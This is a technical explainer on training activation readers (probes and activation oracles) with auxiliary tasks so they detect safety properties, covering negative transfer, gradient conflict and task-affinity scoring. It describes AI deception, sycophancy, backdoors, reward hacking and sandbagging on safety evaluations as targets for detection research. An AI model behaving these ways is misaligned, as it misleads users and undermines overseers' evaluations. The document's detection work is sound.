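# Choosing auxiliary tasks so that activation readers transfer to safety properties

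## Activation readers and the tasks used to train them

An activation reader is a model that takes another model's internal state as input and reports some property of that state. AI safety researchers build such readers because a language model's output does not always show what they need to know. For example, an assistant that lies about a chemistry question can produce the same sentence as one that answers wrongly by mistake. A reader with access to the computation behind the sentence might tell the two cases apart.

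Activation readers learn from examples with known answers, but there are few trustworthy examples of a model deceiving someone. Examples are plentiful for other questions, such as whether a film review is positive or which words came just before a given point in a text. Builders usually train a reader on these questions and hope that the skill carries over to deception. The property the builder wants the reader to detect, here deception, is the *target property*. An *auxiliary task*, or proxy task, is one that has labels available and serves as training for the target. The auxiliary tasks and their proportions make up the *training mixture*. The builder has to choose a mixture, usually without enough deception data to check the choice.

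### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. Activation readers mostly take these vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its own result. The vectors contain much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader".

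The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that outputs one label or score. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

A high score $s$ means that the probe takes the property to be present. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the logistic loss over $n$ labelled examples as small as possible:

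$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and 0 if it does not. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so the example adds about 0.13 to the sum if its label is 1 and about 2.13 if its label is 0. Confident mistakes add the most, so a wrong label on a clear example strongly affects the weights. A small set of doubtful labels can therefore do disproportionate damage.

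The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. Someone without deception labels can fit $w$ on true and false statements, then apply it to an assistant's answers and treat the result as a lie score. This works only to the extent that falsehood and deception lie along similar directions, because a probe cannot take in a new question. In its account of the newer kind of reader, Anthropic describes the need for a separate probe for each property as the main limit of probes.

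### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task in *LatentQA* and fine-tuned a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Earlier methods such as Patchscopes inserted activations into a model without training it to read them. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the problem with this approach is that the inserted vectors are unlike anything the model encountered in training, and fine-tuning on the decoding task fixes it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the range of training questions and gave the readers their current name.

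The subject model is the model whose activations the oracle receives. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses this term, while Karvonen and colleagues use "target model", which can be confused with the target property. The oracle starts as a copy of the subject model.

The subject model processes some text, and the researchers save its activations at one layer for one or more tokens. That layer is a quarter of the way through the model for a third of the training examples, halfway through for another third, and three quarters of the way through for the rest.

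Next, they write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved activation, and a question, in that order. For example, if they saved three activations from layer 18 while the subject model processed a film review, the prompt would contain "Layer 18", three placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The placeholder is an ordinary question mark and has no meaning of its own.

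The oracle begins to process this prompt. At its layer 1 (counting from 0, so after the second layer of the network) it has computed an activation $h_i$ for the $i$-th placeholder. The researchers add the saved vector $v_i$ to it, rescaled to the same length as $h_i$:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose activations had only two entries, with $h_i = (3, 4)$, whose length is 5, and $v_i = (0, 200)$. The formula shrinks $v_i$ to $(0, 5)$, and the sum is $(3, 9)$. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and the rescaling gives each $v_i$ the same length as the $h_i$ it is added to. The original length of $v_i$ is lost, and the oracle receives only its direction. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues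 tried replacement at layer 1, the size of the activations grew 100,000-fold during training, and they switched to addition.

Finally, the oracle writes an answer, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct one. In symbols, for a question $q$, a set of inserted activations $V$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss on one example is

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, q, V)$$

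For the open-weight models, training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the subject model, so the same original weights can be used to produce the activations and, with the adapter on, to answer questions about them.

Because the question is part of the input, the builder can ask a trained oracle about a property that no training example mentioned. Anthropic hopes that oracles will work as probes "on demand", with a written description of the property replacing a labelled dataset. Transfer requires more of an oracle than of a probe, which only reuses a direction. The oracle must connect the words of a new question to the relevant information in the activations.

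### The task families

Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples from three families of task.

| Task family | Example question | Correct answer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional | 64,000 |
| Yes/no classification | Is this a negative review? | Yes | 336,000 |
| Neighbouring text | Can you predict the previous 10 tokens that came before this? | The ten tokens | 600,000 |

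The system-prompt questions come from Pan and colleagues. A system prompt is an instruction given to the model before the conversation starts, such as to talk like a pirate. The oracle gets activations from the system prompt, from the user's message, or from the message and the reply together, and answers questions about how the assistant has been told to behave. When the activations come only from the conversation, the oracle cannot copy the instruction and has to infer it from its effect on later tokens. This family is the closest of the three to the questions that safety researchers ask, because it concerns the assistant's dispositions. However, the labels are written by a language model that sees the system prompt, so they describe the assistant's instructions, which it does not always follow.

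For classification, the researchers turned seven existing datasets into yes/no questions, with 48,000 examples from each. The questions ask whether a statement is true, whether a known relation holds between two things, whether a review is positive, whether a text is about a man or a woman, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a text mentions a given name, and what tense a sentence is in. Human annotators or the datasets' makers had already supplied the labels. Two thirds of the examples give the oracle a single activation from near the end of the text. If it had activations from the whole sequence, it could often answer by text inversion, which means reconstructing the text and reasoning from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examine this shortcut in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

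The third family needs no annotation at all. The researchers take a passage from the web or from a collection of chatbot conversations, give the oracle one or more activations from it, and ask for the tokens just before or just after. The passage is its own answer key, which is why this family could supply 60 per cent of the examples. (The paper's main text puts the spans at 1 to 20 tokens, its appendix at 1 to 50.)

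In behaviour prediction, a later family of tasks, the reader learns to predict what the subject model will do. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, by Vincent Huang and colleagues, trained a reader to predict a model's behaviour from a short list of concepts extracted from its activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one way to make the labels. The researchers sample five replies from the subject model to the same prompt, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes questions and answers about them. Five replies give a better picture of the model's typical behaviour than one would. The researchers train a new role inside the subject model, which also sees the conversation, so the result is not an activation oracle, but the labels would suit one equally well. The paper also describes an oracle that Dami Choi and colleagues built at Transluce, a nonprofit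 research organisation, in August 2026 and trained on behaviour prediction and on reconstructing the input text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made a similar change in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They objected that the system-prompt questions test the oracle on details of a prompt and not on the subject model's own reasoning. They instead had a language model split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The oracle must answer it using activations from the first part.

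Behaviour prediction is attractive because running the subject model determines the correct answer. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, says that training data of this kind can never be "wrong". One of his examples is a program that looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It gives a model coding tasks with and without a notice that the session is a safety evaluation, has another model rate the replies from 0 to 10, and checks whether the average rating drops by more than 1.5 points. Running the program shows whether the rating drops by that much, but not whether such a drop amounts to sandbagging.

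Karvonen and colleagues say that they did not tune the proportions of these tasks in their training mixture much, and they report results from their first settings. Their recipe has nine datasets, counting the seven classification datasets separately, which allows 511 different selections. One training run for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took about 10 hours on a single H100 processor, so trying every selection would take more than 5,000 processor-hours, even without varying the proportions. Work on how the mixture affects the reader has so far compared only a handful of selections.

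### Deception, sycophancy and backdoors

A model deceives when it tries to make someone believe something it does not itself believe. A false statement is not enough, since the model may be mistaken. The true-or-false task in the training mixture can be labeled by checking facts, such as whether Paris is in Italy, but a label for deception also needs evidence of what the model believed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gets this evidence by asking the subject model a biology or chemistry question in a harmless context, then again in a dangerous one, and counting a changed answer as a lie. This is a reasonable proxy, but a strange context might also confuse the model into a sincere error, and the method covers only this kind of lie.

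Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the model's own judgement. The same paper uses moral dilemmas that people have posted online and labels an answer sycophantic if it shifts towards the user's stated view. An agreeable answer alone doesn't show a shift, because the model may have agreed with the user anyway. The label therefore depends on comparing the model's answers with and without pressure from the user, although the activation reader may receive activations from only one of these cases. Sampling adds noise, because a model can change its verdict between two runs of the same prompt.

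A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as a code phrase, appears in its input. Until somebody finds the trigger, every transcript looks normal and there is nothing to label. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden property, so that they know exactly which inputs contain the trigger. But a planted backdoor may not resemble one that arises in some other way. Narrow fine-tuning can leave patterns in the activations that are easy to read, and a reader may learn to spot those. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues used two sets of models meant to keep a secret whose fine-tuning data was 90 per cent ordinary chat.

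Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on activations from the original subject model and then apply it, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies. Both the question and the model producing the activations are therefore new to the oracle.

### Measuring a reader with AUROC

The usual measure of a detector in this field is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

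Suppose a reader scores three deceptive answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest answers at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These answers form twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four honest ones, and the answers at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three. The deceptive answer therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

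If the reader halved all its scores, every answer would fall below 0.5, and a rule that flags answers above 0.5 would miss all three deceptive ones. The AUROC would still be 0.83, because the order would not change. This matters particularly for oracles, because Bauer and colleagues found that those built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to any question. Their accuracy then looks close to chance, even when the strength of their preference for "No" over "Yes" helps distinguish the cases. Researchers therefore score an oracle by comparing how strongly it favours each of two answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies this method to the question of whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. It presents the two options in both orders and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

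Even when a reader has a high AUROC, its user must still choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and if deception is rare, most alarms can be false. Calculating AUROC also requires labels for the target property. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* has 1,500 cases for sycophancy but only 146 for lies under pressure and 40 for reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get credit for it, and warns that scores on its smaller sets may vary a good deal. Someone with only 40 trustworthy examples of deception would likewise struggle to distinguish a good training mixture from one that scored well on those examples by chance.

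## When training on one task harms another

Training on an auxiliary task can also make a reader worse at detecting the target property. Machine-learning researchers studied this effect, called negative transfer, years before activation oracles existed, and most of what they know about it comes from image and text classifiers. They usually attribute it to gradients that pull the model's weights in opposite directions, a shared model too small for all its tasks, or auxiliary data that differ too much from the target data. The remedy depends on the cause. A builder can measure gradients early in training and drop the tasks whose gradients conflict, but this check may miss harm caused by mismatched data.

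### Defining the harm

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define harm by comparing a training algorithm with itself. Let $A$ be the algorithm, $S$ the labelled auxiliary data, $T$ whatever target data the builder has, and $R_T$ the expected loss on new target examples. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R_T(A(S,T)) > R_T(A(\varnothing,T))$$

The left side is the loss with the auxiliary data and the right side is the loss without them. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides. Otherwise a clumsy transfer method could have a higher loss than a well-tuned ordinary one, and we would wrongly attribute the difference to the auxiliary data.

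The definition sets too low a bar when the target has no labels. The right side then describes a model that has learned nothing about the target, which Wang and colleagues call "a weak random model", and almost any model beats it. For an activation oracle, this is the original language model with no training in reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that such models scored near chance on seven classification tasks. By this standard, a mixture that produces a deception reader with an AUROC of 0.6 shows no negative transfer, even if leaving out one task would have raised it to 0.8.

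Training can make a model worse if it is already competent. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on many tasks together lowered the average score of Phi-3, a small language model, from 66.6% to 65.4% on ten test sets, but raised Mistral 7B's from 60.5% to 63.1%. An oracle can't lose competence in this way because it has none before training.

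For readers, a more useful comparison is between two that differ only in whether one auxiliary task was in the mixture. Write $P_T(M)$ for the performance on the target, such as AUROC, of a reader trained on mixture $M$. The effect of adding task $a$ is

$$\Delta(a \mid M) = P_T(M \cup \{a\}) - P_T(M)$$

and a negative value means negative transfer. The builder needs target labels to test the two readers, but not to train them. The value also depends on $M$, so a task can harm one mixture and help another.

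To test whether adding a task harms the others, researchers can increase the total number of training examples or keep it fixed. Karvonen and colleagues did both for the neighbouring-text task. They compared a mixture of 400,000 examples without the task to two mixtures that included it, one with a million examples and one with 400,000. The million-example mixture changes the amount of training as well as its content. In the smaller mixture with the task, neighbouring text makes up 60 per cent of the examples, so the other tasks lose 60 per cent of theirs, and any harm could come from the new task or from having less of the old ones. Bauer and colleagues instead swapped one dataset for another, which can show that the new dataset is better but not that the old one did harm.

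### Conflicting gradients

A model learns by taking small steps that reduce its loss. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. Suppose the model trains on a target task with gradient $g_T$ and an auxiliary task with gradient $g_A$, and the auxiliary task has weight $c$. With step size $\eta$, the weights $\theta$ become

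$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,(g_T + c\,g_A)$$

and for a small step the target loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_T\rVert^2 + c\; g_T \cdot g_A\big)$$

If the product $g_T \cdot g_A$ is negative, training on the auxiliary task undoes some of the progress on the target task. For example, suppose $g_T = (1, 0)$ and $g_A = (-0.5, 1)$. With $c = 1$, the bracket is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so the target loss falls half as fast as it would without the auxiliary task. With $c$ above 2, the bracket is negative and the target loss rises.

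Researchers measure conflict between two tasks by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is negative when the tasks conflict. Some methods for estimating task affinity start from this cosine. Other methods keep the same tasks and change the gradient update. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's gradient.

The conflict could be worse in a LoRA adapter, which most oracles use. An adapter changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and their width, the rank, limits the changes it can make. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a low rank leaves too little room to satisfy different tasks. Its method removes conflicting gradient components within the adapter. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks,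 this recovered 95% of the performance lost by training on the tasks jointly rather than separately.

This is good evidence for the gradient explanation, because it comes from an intervention. But removing part of a gradient also changes how far and how fast the model learns, which could help for other reasons. *EEG-HealthLLM* (2026) reports a case that fits this explanation less well. One adapter learned five health assessments from recordings of brain activity, but the amount of conflict between tasks didn't match their test results. Performance fell on GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, and neither gradient conflict nor a shortage of task-specific capacity seemed to be the main cause.

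### Limited shared capacity

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) analyzes the role of capacity in a simple linear model with $k$ tasks. The correct answer for task $i$ is $x \cdot \theta_i$ plus noise, where $x$ is an input of $d$ numbers. The model first multiplies $x$ by a matrix $B$, shared across tasks, which reduces it to $r$ numbers. Separate weights $A_i$ then turn these into an answer for task $i$.

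If $r$ is at least $k$, $B$ can hold every task's direction, and each $A_i$ can select its own. One of the best solutions is then the one separate training would have found, which neither harms nor helps any task. If $r$ is 1, all the tasks must use a single direction, which $A_i$ can only rescale or reverse. If the tasks need different directions, that single direction has to be a compromise. Sharing can help a task with few labels only if $r$ is small enough to force tasks to share directions, and this constraint also makes harm possible.

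The same trade-off appeared when Wu and colleagues trained a small text model on six classification tasks. Joint training worked best with a shared layer of 100 units, whereas the six best separate models had 1,205 units in total. Joint training raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at classifying types of question fell from 85.7% to 78.7%, a drop that the average alone would not reveal.

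Training on an auxiliary task can harm the target task even when the two tasks have similar directions. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues gave two tasks nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.96) but made their inputs vary along different coordinates. Transfer was negative with few auxiliary examples and became positive only as more were added. The auxiliary inputs hardly varied along the coordinates that mattered most for the target, so many examples were needed to learn the right weights for those coordinates.

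Both the directions and the amounts of data therefore matter. In the slides *Towards a Foundation of Multitask Learning*, Zhang shows that for two linear regressions, the effect of adding auxiliary data depends on the number of target examples and the distance between the two true directions. In some cases any amount of auxiliary data helps, in others only a certain range of amounts helps, and in the rest any amount harms.

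### Distribution shift

A reader trained on encyclopedia sentences may go wrong on an assistant's replies because the activations look different, or because the property that separates true from false sentences doesn't separate honest from deceptive replies. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that treats these two problems separately. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of classifiers, such as all linear probes at a given layer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

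$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The left side, $\varepsilon_T(h)$, is the error rate on the target, which the builder wants to know. The builder can estimate $\varepsilon_S(h)$, the error rate on the auxiliary (source) task, from the auxiliary labels.

The term with $\hat d$ compares unlabelled inputs from the two tasks, $U_S$ and $U_T$. Any two classifiers from the class disagree on some fraction of each set of inputs. The term is half of $\hat d$, which equals the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. If two probes disagree on 1% of encyclopedia sentences but on 40% of assistant replies, the term is at least 0.39. Testing on the sentences would barely distinguish these probes, although at least one of them must be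 wrong on many of the replies.

The square-root term allows for error in estimating $\hat d$ from $m'$ unlabelled examples of each kind, and it shrinks as $m'$ grows. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of classifiers is. For a linear probe with a constant term, $d$ is one more than the number of entries in an activation.

Finally, $\lambda$ is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on both tasks:

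$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big]$$

If falsehood and deception lie along very different directions, no probe can do well on both, and $\lambda$ is large.

A safety researcher can collect as many unlabelled activations as needed, and so can estimate every term on the right side except $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating $\lambda$ takes target labels, and that anyone with enough of them wouldn't need the auxiliary task. In their experiments on reviews of different products, they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible. That is reasonable for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same across products. It is much less safe to assume that a direction for factual falsehood also detects deception.

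The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was higher than the error rate of random guessing. Errors on clothing reviews still followed the bound's general pattern, with classifiers trained on reviews of more distant products making more mistakes.

Ben-David and colleagues also considered training on target and auxiliary examples together. Let $D$ be the sum of the last three terms of the bound, up to small changes in the constants. Once there are more than about $d/D^2$ labelled target examples, the best weight for the auxiliary data is zero, however much of it there is. With $d = 1{,}601$ and $D = 0.715$, values chosen to resemble the review data, the threshold is about 3,130 examples. A probe on activations with 4,096 entries has $d = 4{,}097$, and the same $D$ would put the threshold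 near 8,000. There are far fewer trustworthy examples of deception than that, which is a reason to accept fairly distant auxiliary tasks. However, the threshold comes from a worst-case bound, and a well-regularised probe may need far fewer labels.

A weighted combination of several auxiliary tasks can resemble the target more closely than any one of them does, and a version of the bound accounts for this. A builder who scores tasks one at a time could therefore reject two that would have worked well together.

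### Testing the explanations

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*ForkMerge*, 2023) compared gradient conflict with distribution shift as predictors of harm. They used DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images of the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick doodles. The target task was to recognise objects in one style, and the auxiliary task was to recognise them in other styles.

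To test gradient conflict, researchers trained an image classifier on the target style for 25,000 steps. From that point they repeatedly drew new batches of images, measured the cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients, and took a single step using both gradients. They then compared the model's performance on held-out target images with its performance after a step on the target alone. They ran this test on paintings and on doodles, with several weights for the auxiliary task.

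Gradient conflict and harm were not strongly correlated, and harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting gradient can keep a model from overfitting the target data. To check this, they replaced the auxiliary images with a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, and saw a similar pattern. The penalty can conflict with the target gradient and still improve performance on new images.

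To study distribution shift, they trained on both tasks from the start and varied the auxiliary weight. They measured shift as the model's average uncertainty about its answers to target test images. For paintings, as the weight increased, the model first became surer and more accurate than with target data alone, then less sure and less accurate. For doodles, it became less sure with every increase, and the auxiliary images always did harm. Jiang and colleagues call the pattern for paintings weak negative transfer, because a better weight would avoid the harm, and the pattern for doodles strong negative transfer, because no positive weight would.

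This result favours distribution shift, but it comes from two target tasks in one dataset. Uncertainty is also an indirect measure of shift. It can be measured without target labels, but a deception reader could be confident and wrong.

A larger comparison gives a clearer reason to doubt the gradient explanation. When Jiang and colleagues trained on all the styles with equal weights, accuracy on doodles fell from 73.0% to 50.8%. PCGrad, which removes conflicting parts of the gradients, left it at 50.4%, while their own method, ForkMerge, kept it at 73.0%. ForkMerge trains one copy of the model on the target alone and another on both tasks. At intervals, it averages the two sets of weights in whatever proportion scores best on labelled target examples. If the auxiliary task only does harm, the share given to the copy trained on both tasks can drop to zero. Someone without deception labels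 cannot use this method, because it needs them to choose the proportion.

Jiang and colleagues also trained on each pair of styles with equal weights, and 23 of the 30 combinations did harm. The effect often depended on which style was the target, so a single similarity score for a pair of tasks could not represent it. For example, adding paintings improved accuracy on clip art by 1.4%, while adding clip art reduced accuracy on paintings by 0.8%.

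Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, examined whether harm comes from difficulty in training. They compared separately and jointly trained models at points where both had the same training loss on a task. In one experiment, they split a set of clothing images in half and used one half as the target task. The other half, with either correct or shuffled labels, served as the auxiliary task. As expected, the correct labels helped and the shuffled ones harmed. The difference on new images appeared long before training loss approached its minimum. Because the models had fitted the target data equally well, failure to fit that data could not explain the difference.

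They then looked at other features of training, such as how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Researchers had linked these features to performance on new data in single-task models, but none of the features explained why some tasks gained from joint training and others lost.

To study gradient conflict itself, Mueller and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, an image dataset, into 20 small tasks. They chose flowers, fish and a group of vehicles as targets, and trained each with many random sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. They measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks. A lower cosine went with worse values on all the features of training they had studied, with absolute correlations between 0.59 and 0.83. But its absolute correlations with accuracy on new images were only 0.18 for flowers and 0.21 for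 vehicles, and could easily have arisen by chance. For fish, the absolute correlation was 0.76, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts, and the set of tasks that conflicted most gave the best accuracy.

The number of tasks may account for some of this. If the gradients of $k$ tasks all had the same length and were at right angles, the cosine between one of them and their sum would be $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.71 for 2 tasks and 0.22 for 20. The cosines in the experiment covered about that range. A low cosine may therefore partly reflect a larger mixture, and the fish task may have gained from the additional images. Still, a builder who used the cosine to choose tasks would have done badly on fish and little better than chance on the other two.

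### An example with one direction

A small calculation shows how the same auxiliary task can help or harm. Suppose a linear reader has a single direction and no constant term. It answers "yes" when an input lies on one side of a boundary at right angles to that direction. The inputs come from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which means that they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. If the reader's direction is off by an angle $\phi$, it gives wrong answers only for inputs in the two wedges between its boundary and the correct one. The wedges take up $2\phi$ of the full 360 degrees, so

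$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\phi}{180^\circ}$$

Suppose the correct direction for the auxiliary task is 60 degrees from the correct direction for the target task, and joint training produces a reader halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. Joint training then helps if target labels are so scarce that training on them alone would leave the reader 45 degrees off, but hurts if there are enough labels that training on them alone would leave it only 10 degrees off.

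| Target labels | Accuracy without the auxiliary task | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (guessing) | 67% | +17 |
| Scarce | 75% | 83% | +8 |
| Ample | 94% | 83% | −11 |

The auxiliary task is the same in every row. It helps when the alternative is poor and harms when the alternative is good. (In practice, a growing number of target labels would pull joint training towards the target, unless the builder kept the weights of the two tasks equal.)

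Gradients would be a poor guide to whether the auxiliary task helps or harms here. If a reader with logistic loss starts with all its weights at zero, the expected gradients of the two tasks have a cosine of 0.5, which suggests that the tasks are compatible. At the minimum of the joint loss, the two gradients must cancel, so they point in exactly opposite directions whether the auxiliary task has raised accuracy by 8 points or lowered it by 11.

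The Ben-David bound does better, but only if $\lambda$ is known. The two tasks have identically distributed inputs, so the divergence is zero. With unlimited data, the reader trained only on the auxiliary task has no source error, and the square-root term is also zero. For any direction between the two correct ones, the errors on the two tasks add up to 60/180, so $\lambda$ is one third. The bound on the target error is therefore 33%, which exactly matches the reader's 67% accuracy. A builder who examined only unlabelled inputs would see no sign of a problem, because the two distributions are identical.

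The calculation also applies to mixtures of auxiliary tasks when the target has no labels. Assume that all the directions lie in one plane and that joint training again produces a direction halfway between the two tasks. An auxiliary task 20 degrees from the target gives 89% accuracy by itself. Adding the 60-degree task on the same side moves the reader to 40 degrees and lowers accuracy to 78%, which is negative transfer even though both readers easily beat guessing. If the first task is instead 40 degrees from the target on the opposite side from the 60-degree task, it gives 78% by itself. Adding the 60-degree task then moves the reader to within 10 degrees of the target and raises accuracy to 94%, because the two tasks' errors largely cancel.

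### From one direction to an oracle

An activation oracle has much more capacity than this linear reader. The oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* use rank-64 adapters, and the one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses rank-16 adapters on every linear layer. An oracle can use one direction to judge whether a statement is true and another to judge whether a review is positive, rather than an average of the two. The example's halfway assumption and percentages therefore don't apply to oracles.

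However, more capacity doesn't guarantee transfer. In Wu and colleagues' linear model, tasks neither help nor harm each other when there is enough capacity for all of them. An oracle could similarly learn a separate method for each kind of training question and have no method that works for a new kind. This is only an analogy, because their model has separate output weights $A_i$ for each task, whereas an oracle uses one adapter and one text output for all its tasks and can distinguish them only by the wording of the question.

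When a target has no labels, the wording of the question has to specify the task, because there are no labelled target examples to train on. An oracle asked whether the assistant is lying might apply the method it learned for judging whether a statement is true. It would then make the same kind of mistake as the reader that is 60 degrees off, and the mistake might again be undetectable from unlabelled activations. $\Delta(a \mid M)$ would also still depend on the baseline and the rest of the mixture, because that dependence follows from its definition and not from the geometry.

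The shared text output can also cause harm, which the linear example leaves out. An auxiliary task can change how readily an oracle answers "Yes", whatever the activations contain. Qwen-based oracles are biased enough towards "No" for this to matter. On detecting sycophancy, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. A new training task that corrected this bias would sharply raise accuracy without making the oracle any better at detecting sycophancy, and a task that worsened the bias would look like negative transfer. The AUROC would stay the same in both cases.

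AUROC doesn't help with open-ended answers, where an oracle can learn to guess. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the system-prompt questions encourage guessing, because the activations often don't contain the details needed to answer them. The oracle still has to produce an answer in training, and it may keep guessing on questions about deception. Factors other than the tasks also matter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles whose training differed only in the subject model that supplied the activations.

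## Estimating task affinity from gradients

Someone building a reader wants to know $\Delta(a \mid M)$, the change in target performance from adding task $a$ to mixture $M$, without training a reader on every mixture. Task affinity is a number that estimates such effects, and the estimates that take the least compute use gradients from a single joint training run. The angle between two gradients at one point in training poorly predicted whether joint training would do harm, so researchers have tried averages over a whole run, linear approximations of the finished model, and corrections learned from a few measured mixtures. Task groups chosen with these scores are usually better than groups chosen at random. But the scores predict the gain from joint training only roughly, and they all require labelled examples of the target task.

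### Inter-task affinity

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measure what a training step on one task does to the loss on another. They train one network on all the tasks. The tasks share most of its weights, $\theta$, and each task also has a small output layer of its own. At a given moment in training, the researchers record the loss on task $j$, take a trial step on the shared weights using only the gradient of task $i$, and record the loss on task $j$ again for the same batch of examples. Then they undo the trial step and continue with ordinary joint training. The inter-task affinity of $i$ onto $j$ at step $t$ is

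$$Z^t_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\theta^t - \eta \nabla L_i(\theta^t))}{L_j(\theta^t)}$$

Suppose the loss on task $j$ is 2.00. If the step on task $i$ lowers it to 1.90, the affinity is $1 - 1.90/2.00 = 0.05$. If the step raises it to 2.04, the affinity is $-0.02$. A positive affinity means the step helped task $j$. Dividing by the earlier loss lets us compare tasks whose losses have different scales.

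The affinity of $i$ onto $j$ usually differs from the affinity of $j$ onto $i$, because the two tasks swap roles: one supplies the step and the other supplies the loss. For a small step, with $g_i$ and $g_j$ as the gradients of the two losses, the formula is approximately

$$Z^t_{i \to j} \approx \frac{\eta\; g_i \cdot g_j}{L_j}$$

The affinities in the two directions have the same numerator, $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$, but different losses in the denominator. If the numerator is 0.10, $L_j$ is 2.00 and $L_i$ is 0.50, the affinity of $i$ onto $j$ is 0.05 and that of $j$ onto $i$ is 0.20. Because only the sizes of the losses differ, the two affinities have the same sign at any one small step. Jiang and colleagues, however, found pairs of image styles in which the first helped the second but the second harmed the first. An averaged affinity can match such a case only if the gradients agree at some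 points in training and conflict at others, or if the steps are large enough for the curvature of the loss to matter.

### From scores to groups

The affinity measured at a single training step is noisy, so Fifty and colleagues average it over the whole run. Measuring it every ten steps worked as well as measuring it at every step and was about three times as fast.

The next step in Task Affinity Grouping (TAG) is to choose which tasks to train together, given a limit on the number of networks. In a group of three or more tasks, each task's score is the average of the other tasks' affinities onto it. The best set of groups has the highest total score, counting each task only in the network that will be used for it. A branch-and-bound search finds this set without trying every possibility.

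Take three of the classification tasks used to train oracles, with invented affinities:

| Step on | Onto truth | Onto entailment | Onto tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Entailment | 0.05 | – | 0.02 |
| Tense | −0.02 | 0.01 | – |

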